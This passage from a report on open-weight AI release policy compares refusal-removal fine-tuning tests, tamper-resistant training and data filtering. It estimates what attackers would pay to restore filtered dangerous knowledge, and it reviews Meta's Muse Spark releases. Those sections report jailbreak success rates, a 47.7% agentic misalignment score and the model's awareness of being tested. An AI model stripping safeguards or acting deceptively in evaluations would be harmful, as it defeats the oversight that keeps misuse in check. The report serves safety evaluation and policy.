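Thinking Machines reports that these organisations found no ability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models and, where relevant, no meaningfully weaker safeguards.

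For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company says the study was meant to elicit worst-case capabilities, but it reports only removing refusals and does not mention training the models in biology or hacking.

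Thinking Machines published no scores from any of the tests for dangerous ability. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does give results for refusals, including 98.6% on a test that uses known tricks to get around them. But the company says refusals are not a durable safeguard for open weights, so this figure is weak evidence about the risk from modified copies.

The model card's general scores offer some indirect support for the company's conclusion. On one coding test, Inkling solved 54.3% of the tasks and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved 62.1%. On another, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. Inkling therefore plausibly did not advance the dangerous abilities of open models, although coding scores cannot establish this for biology.

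### Comparing the two designs

| | OpenAI: gpt-oss | Thinking Machines: Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Modification | Removed refusals and trained the model in biology or hacking | Removed refusals |
| Assumed attacker | Technically skilled, with a seven-figure computing budget | Not specified |
| Standard for release | OpenAI's High threshold and a comparison with open models | Comparison with open models |
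| Outside involvement | Three reviewers of the method; SecureBio also tested a fine-tuned version | Four organisations tested Inkling; no reported review of the fine-tuning |
| Disclosure | Scores and an outline of the method, but no pass marks for High | Conclusions only |

OpenAI simulated a much stronger attacker than Thinking Machines did. In 2025, it found that removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the gain in biology for gpt-oss. Further training might therefore have added little to Inkling, but OpenAI's finding covers only one model. OpenAI learned it by doing the extra training, and Thinking Machines would need to do the same to know whether it holds for Inkling.

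Neither design was clearly more independent. FAR.AI and the other outside testers worked with Inkling itself, which is better than judging a method from a draft and transcripts, as METR did. But Thinking Machines gives only a short summary of the testers' findings, while METR published its own account and criticised OpenAI in it. An outside group that could fine-tune the candidate model and publish its results freely would improve on both designs.

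OpenAI disclosed far more than Inkling's developer did. Other researchers can see which tests the fine-tuned gpt-oss nearly passed and question the interpretation, but readers of the Inkling results cannot check the developer's claim that its models were "comparable".

Thinking Machines also asked the narrower question of whether its models would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of small advances could bring open models to a High level without any single release making a clear difference.

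### How much a passed test supports

Both companies present their fine-tuning tests as estimates of the worst case, but each test only shows what one team achieved. If the test is sound, anyone with the same skills and resources could reach the same score, and someone with more could exceed it.

A result above *H* is therefore strong evidence against release. A result below *H* supports release only if

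*W* − *T* < *H* − *T*,

meaning that attackers cannot improve on the developer's result by more than the safety margin. For gpt-oss, nobody knows the left side and OpenAI has not published what outsiders would need to calculate the right side.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why *W* may exceed *T*. Their training data was fairly small and did not cover important skills, including attacking previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, although other researchers have improved results with software that divides a long task among several agents. They did not restore the material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A comparison with o4-mini, which had no such filtering, suggests that restoring it would not bring an easy gain but does not rule out a larger one.

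Attackers can also combine models. OpenAI's model card lists gpt-oss's inability to process images as a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory. An attacker could work around this limit by having another model describe the images, so testing gpt-oss alone would miss part of what the two models could do together.

Repeated attempts can raise a score as well. Wallace and colleagues use the formula

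share of tasks solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*),

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, *k* is the number of attempts, and *α* allows for the tendency of a model to repeat its mistakes. Suppose *p* is 1%. If the attempts are independent, *α* is 1 and reaching 75% takes 138 attempts. If *α* is 0.8, it takes 473. For gpt-oss on the professional hacking exercises, they estimate 367 attempts. That would be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

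The main reply to these concerns is that OpenAI's researchers were much better at modifying a model than most attackers would be. They had biology data that took expertise to assemble and some of the best training methods in the industry. OpenAI's biology threshold covers help for novices, few of whom could organise a comparable effort. The test may well have overstated the danger from an ordinary criminal.

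There is also some evidence that *T* was close to the limit for the methods available in 2025. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve the results. In cybersecurity, none of the alternative training and prompting methods added more than four percentage points. If several approaches all stop at about the same level, a large hidden ability is less likely, though a new method could still find one.

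This reply is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A model that cannot complete any of the simulated attacks probably has a wide margin. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI had begun treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss. The margin in biology may therefore have been no larger than the improvement from one generation of models to the next.

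In-house expertise is also a temporary advantage, because training methods spread and get cheaper, and the weights of gpt-oss will still be available. A test may therefore overstate what a criminal could do in 2025 but understate what the same person could do a few years later.

A developer can learn more about *W* before release by letting outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. Thinking Machines did this with its next model, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). On 5 November it offered the model through Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Customers may find improvements that the company's staff missed, but a week gives them little time, and a serious attacker would have good reason to wait until the weights can be downloaded.

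## Safeguards built to survive modification

Meta's 2026 framework allows release with mitigations, but for public weights the mitigations have to keep working after others retrain the model. Researchers call such safeguards tamper-resistant and have tried two main ways to build them. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or train the model so that later harmful fine-tuning fails. Data filtering has lasted longer in tests so far, but an attacker who has the missing material can undo it with few resources.

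### What the two approaches are meant to prevent

Data filtering is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, since refusal training leaves it there for an attacker to recover. Before pretraining, the main training run, a program searches the training documents and removes those on a dangerous subject, such as making viruses more infectious. An attacker then has to teach the model that subject, which takes suitable documents as well as computing power.

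Filtering also deprives honest users of the same knowledge. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need the papers that the filter removes. Filters make mistakes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering can be expensive and reduce the quality of the remaining data.

Tamper-resistant training usually starts with a model that may already have the dangerous knowledge. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen methods and found two aims. Some methods are designed to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. Others let it progress but are designed to make it ruin the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but is useless.

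In several of these methods, the developer simulates a short round of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and checks how harmful the model would become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have less effect, and repeats the process many times. The developer also has to keep training the model on ordinary tasks, because the changes that block an attack can damage other abilities.

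### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of filtering for open-weight language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list based on papers about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

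O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried a harder format in which the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

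They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, updating the weights about 10,000 times. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards. Changing the model's internal signals as it processed a question worked better, raising its multiple-choice scores but not its scores in the harder format.

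A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a summary of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, made the models worse at using the summaries. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries.

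O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is convincing when the attacker needs a single fact, but less so when a project requires combining dozens of papers, which a capable model might do much better than a novice.

The experiment also provides little evidence about advanced models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions, and they did not turn any of the models into chatbots or agents. They acknowledge that better attacks might recover more.

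Filtering training data probably works better against biological weapons than against scams or deception. Detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of their sources. A tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests does not depend on particular facts, and O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

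### Larger models and other subjects

Later experiments suggest that filtering removes more ability as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, which can cut a medical phrase out of an unrelated article. With token filtering, their largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

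A filter that removes a lot of ability is not necessarily hard to undo. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text until the models matched the unfiltered one. They compared how much text this took with how much it took to reverse unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. For the largest model, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, although they compared it with different safeguards and used a different subject.

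Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, filtering removed much of the models' ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins, with almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered versions on viral proteins, but 99% as much on non-viral ones.

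Fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed the effect. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences cost between $47 and $79 in computing. At the same rate, a model with 150 million parameters would cost about $1 to restore. It is encouraging that the cost rose faster than the number of parameters, but it was still trivial for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning relative to their original training, but Rathi and Radford found that they needed less.

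Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100. One fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on an Nvidia H200 chip, which costs about $50 at $5 an hour. They treat 305 million tokens as roughly the amount of training needed to recover the missing ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted that amount. Either way, an attacker could easily afford the computing, but would also need suitable training data.

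Anthropic tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, while preserving its useful abilities. That reduction could bring a borderline model below a threshold, but it leaves most of the measured ability in place.

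Much less evidence shows that filtering training data works for models as large as those companies now release. Moonshot's cuts to the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro only modestly reduced the model's ability to exploit software flaws, possibly because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill. Thinking Machines suggests that biology may be easier to filter, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental results that a model learns from particular documents. But it also warns that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. Results from a model with 6.9 billion parameters cannot settle whether one with hundreds of billions could do so.

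Another method may take less away from honest users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small removable modules to a model and steered what it learned about each sensitive subject into a separate module. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved scientists. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and it removed more of the unwanted ability in larger models. But the simulated attacker fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the ability.

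### Training against harmful fine-tuning

Researchers began proposing methods for making models resist harmful fine-tuning in 2023, and several early ones seemed to work against the attacks their inventors tried. Later evaluations showed that small changes, such as different training data or another random seed, could overturn these results. Some methods also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid the existing techniques.

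Zloczower and colleagues tested whether newer methods still work when the attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned each model with three passes through a set of 9,000 harmful requests and answers. They did this at three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, for a total of 72 runs.

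In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended model. Some defences partly succeeded. One kept harmfulness low in one model throughout the attack, and in some other runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability.

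Zloczower and colleagues argue that these defences generally fail because the developer has to choose one before release, usually by preparing for a limited attack, and the attacker can then train beyond that limit. Simulating a longer attack would make the defence harder to remove, but the attacker could still respond by training for longer.

This study shows that a developer should not treat resistance to a short attack as lasting protection. It does not show how dangerous the modified models were, because it measured how readily the models gave harmful answers, not whether the answers would help someone build a weapon.

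Methods are also hard to compare because researchers have used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. A shared test makes it harder for a developer to choose only attacks its safeguard can withstand.

### What a developer would have to show

Before counting one of these safeguards as reducing residual risk, a developer should specify the resources it assumes an attacker has, including money, data, time and expertise. It should base these on the best-resourced person or company likely to publish a modified copy of the model, even one with no harmful purpose, rather than on a typical criminal. A typical criminal can download a copy that someone more skilled has modified.

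The developer then needs to measure how hard the safeguards are to remove, by trying several methods of attack and continuing until the dangerous ability returns or the budget runs out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends testing other modifications as well as fine-tuning, such as directly editing a model's knowledge or pruning (removing some of its weights). It finds that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of this kind.

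An attacker trying to undo filtering needs training data as well as computing, and the cost of that data is the best argument that filtering provides more protection than the computing bill suggests. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training material. But this barrier disappears if someone publishes a suitable dataset. Researchers can already apply for access to the dataset used in *Deep Ignorance*, although its contents are relatively harmless.

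The developer should also compare removing the safeguard with other ways to get the same ability, such as supplying documents to the model or using a different model. A safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove provides little protection if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere for $5,000.

Suppose a developer filters dangerous biology out of a model that uses 42 billion parameters for each token, as Muse Spark Open does. Computing costs rise roughly in proportion to this number and to the amount of training text. Repeating the $50 attack from *Deep Ignorance* would therefore cost

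$50 × 42 ÷ 6.9 ≈ $300.

If the larger model needed ten times as much text, the cost would be about $3,000. This excludes the extra expense of fitting a very large model into memory, but the cost of computing alone would still be a weak barrier.

Suppose also that collecting the text costs $100,000, that the developer assumes an attacker with $50,000, and that it considers a score of 60 out of 100 on a test of dangerous biology too high. It measures these results:

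| Route | Cost to the attacker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Use the filtered model as released | $0 | 30 |
| Use another company's open-weight model | $0 | 40 |
| Supply the filtered model with relevant papers | $1,000 | 45 |
| Fine-tune it on the full dataset | $103,000 | 75 |
| Fine-tune it on 5% of the dataset and supply papers | $6,150 | 62 |

A developer that tested only full fine-tuning would conclude that removing the safeguard requires twice the attacker's budget. The combined attack exceeds the limit using about an eighth of that budget, so the developer cannot count the filter as sufficient mitigation.

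If the combined attack scored only 55, the filter would pass against this attacker. That conclusion would hold only until someone published the full dataset, which would cut the cost of reaching 75 to $3,000. If the other company's model already scored 75, attackers would have no reason to remove the filter, so even a perfect filter would do little to reduce the overall danger.

### Use in released models

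Several developers report filtering training data, but for different purposes. OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data with filters it had built for GPT-4o, according to the model card quoted by Fortune (2025). Moonshot's filtering targeted hacking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal information and sexual content, which would not keep a model from learning about weapons, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future models.

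Meta lists data filtering among the protections for its hosted Muse Spark model. When it announced Muse Spark Open, Meta did not mention data filtering or claim that the model's safeguards would survive retraining. None of these developers appears to have reported using tamper-resistant training in a released model.

Filtering is also common in specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues cite Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

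In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering for harmful content had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Moonshot has since published scores with and without filtering. This is a considerable improvement, but the scores do not show how much it would cost to train the missing skills back into the model.

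## Meta's turn away from open release and its partial return

Meta published the weights of each new generation of its models from Llama 2 in July 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Six months later it published the weights of an updated version, but kept a stronger model closed. Meta cited safety as a reason for caution, but its business was changing at the same time, so it is hard to separate its safety motives from its commercial ones.

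### The July 2025 letter

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest case for open release in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1. He argued partly on commercial grounds, writing that releasing Llama "doesn’t undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research". Most AI companies sell access to their models and would lose customers if they gave the weights away, but Meta earns most of its money from advertising. The news article *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* cited this argument a year later, when he published a more cautious letter.

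In his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta's framework, then five months old, already ruled out releasing a high-risk model, so the letter was not a full reversal. But Zuckerberg was now telling developers directly that they could not count on getting the weights of every future model.

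Meta's commercial position had also changed. In June 2025 it had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. It put its AI work under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Llama 4 had damaged Meta's reputation, partly because the company had boosted the model's benchmark scores with specialised versions it never released (Fortune, 2026). The article on the letter explains the change by noting that closed models give a company more control over how it makes money, and that Zuckerberg made his earlier argument before Meta felt it was falling behind. Zuckerberg himself gave safety as the reason.

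### The closed launch of Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and made it available mainly through its own assistant, Meta AI. *Life After Llama* reports that the closed release worried developers who had built projects on Llama. But Zuckerberg said on the day of the launch that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). These would still have to pass the safety check that Axios had reported two days earlier.

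The test results gave Meta a reason to hesitate. In a preparedness report dated 28 April, Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before mitigations, because it could not rule out that a public deployment would materially contribute to one of its threat scenarios. It rated the model "moderate or lower" for cyberattacks and loss of control. After mitigations, it rated all three risks moderate or lower.

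Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on "bottlenecks", the difficult steps that might hold up an attacker.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A was ahead of Muse Spark on the biological test, level on operations and behind on chemistry. Meta's framework compares outcomes with what people can do without general-purpose AI, so a dangerous model does not become moderate-risk just because a rival has released another one. The framework therefore gave limited weight to any argument from these scores that publishing Muse Spark's weights would add little to what attackers could already download.

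Outside testers supported the moderate cyber rating. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Muse Spark reliably solved straightforward exercises and solved four of six hard or expert-level exercises at least once. The model could scout a network and sometimes break in, but it could not complete an attack from start to finish.

Muse Spark scored 47.7% on a test of agentic misalignment, where lower is better, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0%. The example criterion in Meta's framework allows up to 50%. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed awareness of being tested more often than any model it had previously examined. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or launch decisions. This makes it less likely that the model was hiding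 its abilities, though Meta acknowledges that behavioural tests cannot rule out sufficiently sophisticated deception.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and the second high-risk area

In July 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 through Meta AI and, for outside developers, through an API. Developers could now connect the model to their own tools and agent software, so Meta based its assessment on API access, which it considered the riskiest way to use the model.

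The pre-mitigation chemical and biological rating stayed high. Meta found more ability on some tests but no qualitatively new danger. The larger change was in cybersecurity, where Meta could no longer rule out a high rating.

On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 65.4% in April to 92.9% in July. On CyberGym, another test of practical hacking skill, its score rose from 43.5% to 59.0%. Muse Spark 1.1 still did badly on the most demanding tests. It completed 0.5% of the multi-step scenarios in CyScenarioBench, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and scored 0.8% on ExploitGym, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. Meta therefore seems to have rated the model cautiously, treating strong results on the simpler tests as enough to leave the question open.

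The new version was also much harder to misuse. In one test, attempts to get around its refusals succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 25.2% for the first Muse Spark. Its agentic misalignment score fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. By October, Meta had a more capable model than in April, and it behaved considerably better as long as nobody retrained it.

### Mitigations that depend on Meta running the model

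Meta describes three main mitigations for both versions: the model refuses dangerous requests, and Meta detects and deters people who repeatedly try to misuse it and monitors users' activity over long periods for signs of a potential attacker. For 1.1, Meta adapted these to the API and added others, which it did not describe in full because doing so could help people evade them.

Refusal training is the only safeguard that is part of the weights. Meta must run the service itself to spot a user who asks for one harmless-looking step of a weapons project each week, since no single request would reveal the plan.

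Even the refusal results depend partly on Meta's service. Muse Spark gave safe responses to 98.0% of requests on BioTIER, well above the 80% in the framework's example criteria, but Meta tested the deployed system, and the weights alone could score lower. Before the April launch, outside red teamers found a handful of ways around the model's refusals, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI.

For an open release, the rating before mitigations is therefore more informative than the one after them, though it is still not a worst case. Meta tested a "helpful-only" version of 1.1, which reasonably approximates a copy whose refusals someone has removed, but not one that an attacker has also trained on dangerous subjects.

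The same problem arises with a variant of the first model that coordinates several agents. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* says the company could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. Meta relied on the same mitigations to reduce that risk and offered the variant only as a chat service within Meta AI.

### The August essay and Muse Glimmer

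On 10 August 2026, Meta announced a return to open weights. It published the small model Muse Glimmer, promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and released an essay by Zuckerberg of more than 6,000 words.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg presents "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argues that restricting advanced AI to a few institutions would create a dangerous concentration of power, and that history gives little reason to trust a powerful institution to look after everyone else. Because people disagree about what makes a good life, he wants each person to direct the technology for themselves.

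The argument about concentrated power is serious, but it isn't enough to decide whether to publish a particular model's weights. A balance of power protects people best when defence is about as easy as attack. Companies can use a widely available model that finds software flaws to fix their own programs, but giving everyone a model that helps make a virus does not give the potential victims a vaccine.

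Wide access does not always require open weights. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction in which customers can pay for more computing power. Meta could offer both through a service it runs and monitors. Open weights would also let people use the model without Meta's permission, which matters a great deal if the concern is that Meta itself might become too powerful.

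News coverage emphasised competition. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) interpreted the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the US government for help against rivals who distil their models. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* highlighted Zuckerberg's contrast between AI for individuals and the controlled access that other companies sell. Fortune (2026) described his campaign as a battle against Chinese rivals, and noted that Llama had given Meta influence over other developers while competitors earned more from closed models.

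Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark, was a fairly cautious first step back towards open release. Its model card, reproduced in arpecious's *Optime 30B* on Hugging Face, lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Muse Spark was high-risk in biology before mitigations, so some of its dangerous knowledge could have passed to Muse Glimmer, though a model this small probably lost much of it.

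### Muse Spark Open

Meta had promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It published them on 15 October, more than nine weeks after the announcement, under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta did not explain the timing, but it had to prepare a separate version for open release. In an account published by PyTorch, Meta engineers wrote that additional safety training made this version more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails".

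Someone who downloads the model and runs it unchanged should therefore get more refusals than from the ordinary weights, though retraining could still remove that behavior.

Meta announced that the model met its framework's thresholds for release, but gave no rating before mitigations and did not mention any dangerous fine-tuning.

| Model | Access | Rating before mitigations | After mitigations |
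|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Meta AI | High for chemical and biological risk; moderate or lower for cyber | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Chat within Meta AI | High not ruled out for chemical and biological risk | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta AI and API | High for chemical and biological risk; high not ruled out for cyber | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Open | Public weights | Not given in the announcement | Met the thresholds for release |

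The earlier ratings make the missing one important. Muse Spark 1.2 succeeded a model that Meta had considered potentially high-risk in two areas, and it was probably at least as capable. Meta could have concluded that its weights were safe to publish for several reasons:

- Meta may have removed dangerous abilities from the open version. The announcement mentions only additional safety training, which usually teaches a model to refuse.
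- New tests may have settled the doubt. In July Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack, and better evidence might have allowed it to do so by October.
- The thresholds may have changed. Meta assessed Muse Spark Open under its new Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which might, for example, compare a model with open-weight models that already exist.
- Meta may have counted refusals as sufficient mitigation.

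The first two would be good reasons for release. The third would depend on whether the new thresholds are sensible, and the last would leave the original danger largely in place. To show which explanation is right, Meta would need to publish the rating before mitigations and the scores of a version it had trained on dangerous subjects.

Irregular's April results are not a substitute, because they are about a model that was much weaker at hacking than its July successor. The Apollo finding is also about the earlier model.

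Lambert, whose reaction was mostly favourable, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin and estimated that it and Reflection's Beam had roughly halved the gap with the best Chinese models. He counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one if these two are excluded. His comparison explains why American developers welcomed the release, but a ranking of general ability cannot show whether the model is safe to publish.

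### The models Meta kept closed

Three days before Muse Spark Open, Meta released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, without its weights. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged the open model falls short of Muse Wonder. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang referred to security and performance. "Security" could mean preventing misuse or protecting the weights from theft, and "performance" could refer to a technical limitation or a competitive advantage, so the main reason is unclear from these words.

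Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September without promising to release its weights. Meta's engineers say that it shares a base model with Muse Spark Open, and a model gains most of its factual knowledge before a developer trains it as an assistant. Anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open therefore probably already has most of the biological knowledge in 1.3.

They lack the later training that distinguishes 1.3. That training could matter for safety, especially in hacking, where practice at long tasks can make a model more effective. It could also be why 1.3 is the better product. Keeping 1.3 closed would do little to withhold dangerous knowledge, so the main effect may be to preserve Meta's commercial advantage.

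### Safety and commercial explanations

Safety is a plausible reason for the closed launch in April. Meta had found high chemical and biological risk, two of its main mitigations required a hosted service, and its framework would not have allowed an open release unless other mitigations reduced the risk enough. But the July 2025 letter came about nine months before the launch, so the final test results cannot explain why Meta first became cautious. That caution could have come from concern about future models, the cost of catching up with OpenAI, or the wish to earn more from the resulting models.

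The closed launch does little to distinguish these motives, because both would usually lead to the same decision. Suppose that, given the test results, a company concerned only with safety would keep Muse Spark closed 95% of the time, and a company concerned only with revenue would do so 80% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should then put the chance of the safety motive at

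0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

The partial return is somewhat easier to explain commercially. Muse Spark had become more capable since April, and Meta's announcement contains no evidence that the model's underlying danger had decreased. Chinese companies dominated open-weight AI, and Meta could regain influence among developers by publishing a model that was no longer its best, while still attracting paying customers with Muse Wonder. The licence also requires large companies to reach a separate agreement with Meta, which protects some of the commercial value of the weights.

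If a company concerned only with safety would have published Muse Spark Open 30% of the time, and one concerned only with commercial advantage 60% of the time, the same calculation puts the probability of the safety motive at 33%. But if Meta showed that the model stayed below the high-risk threshold after a serious attempt to train it for dangerous uses, a safety-minded company might be as likely to publish it as a commercial one. In that case, the release would not be evidence for either motive.

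The numbers are invented, and real companies have mixed motives. Meta gave the open version additional safety training, which suggests that safety affected how it released the model, even if it decided whether to release it based on competition. It may also have wanted to protect its reputation, since a disaster involving its weights would be bad for business.

A decision in which the commercial and safety motives conflict would be better evidence. If Meta kept a model closed despite rating its risk as moderate even after training it to perform dangerous tasks, its reason would probably be commercial. Safety would be the more likely reason if a test result led Meta to cancel an open release it had already promised to developers.

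## How OpenAI, Google and other mainly closed developers release weights

OpenAI, Google and xAI keep their best models on their own servers, but each has also published the weights of weaker or older ones. Their safety frameworks mostly describe hosted models. The policy question is whether a model whose weights they release has to meet the same standard as one they host, when most of the hosted model's safeguards run on the company's servers and are not released with the weights.

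Developers can reasonably use the same threshold for dangerous ability whether or not they release a model's weights, because a model that could help a novice make a weapon is no less dangerous when someone else runs it. But the tests have to cover modified copies, and only protections that still work after someone downloads the weights should count. OpenAI's framework comes fairly close to this approach. Google allows itself an exception for open release, and xAI appears to have no separate rules for releasing weights.

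The industry has no shared standard for releasing weights. METR's overview of twelve published frameworks, including Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, lists protecting weights from theft as a common element, but not rules for publishing them. Özcan and colleagues also found no common standard in July 2025, and noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

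### OpenAI's ceiling for open weights

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions published weights twice. Releasing the weights of an existing model can trigger a new review if earlier reports on its abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Under the framework, testers should also match their methods to the access attackers will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Even then, OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

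The thresholds are the same for hosted and published models. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The framework suggests three arguments a safety team could make about malicious users:

- Robustness: users cannot get dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands attempts to trick it.
- Usage monitoring: OpenAI catches misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
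- Trust-based access: the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm.

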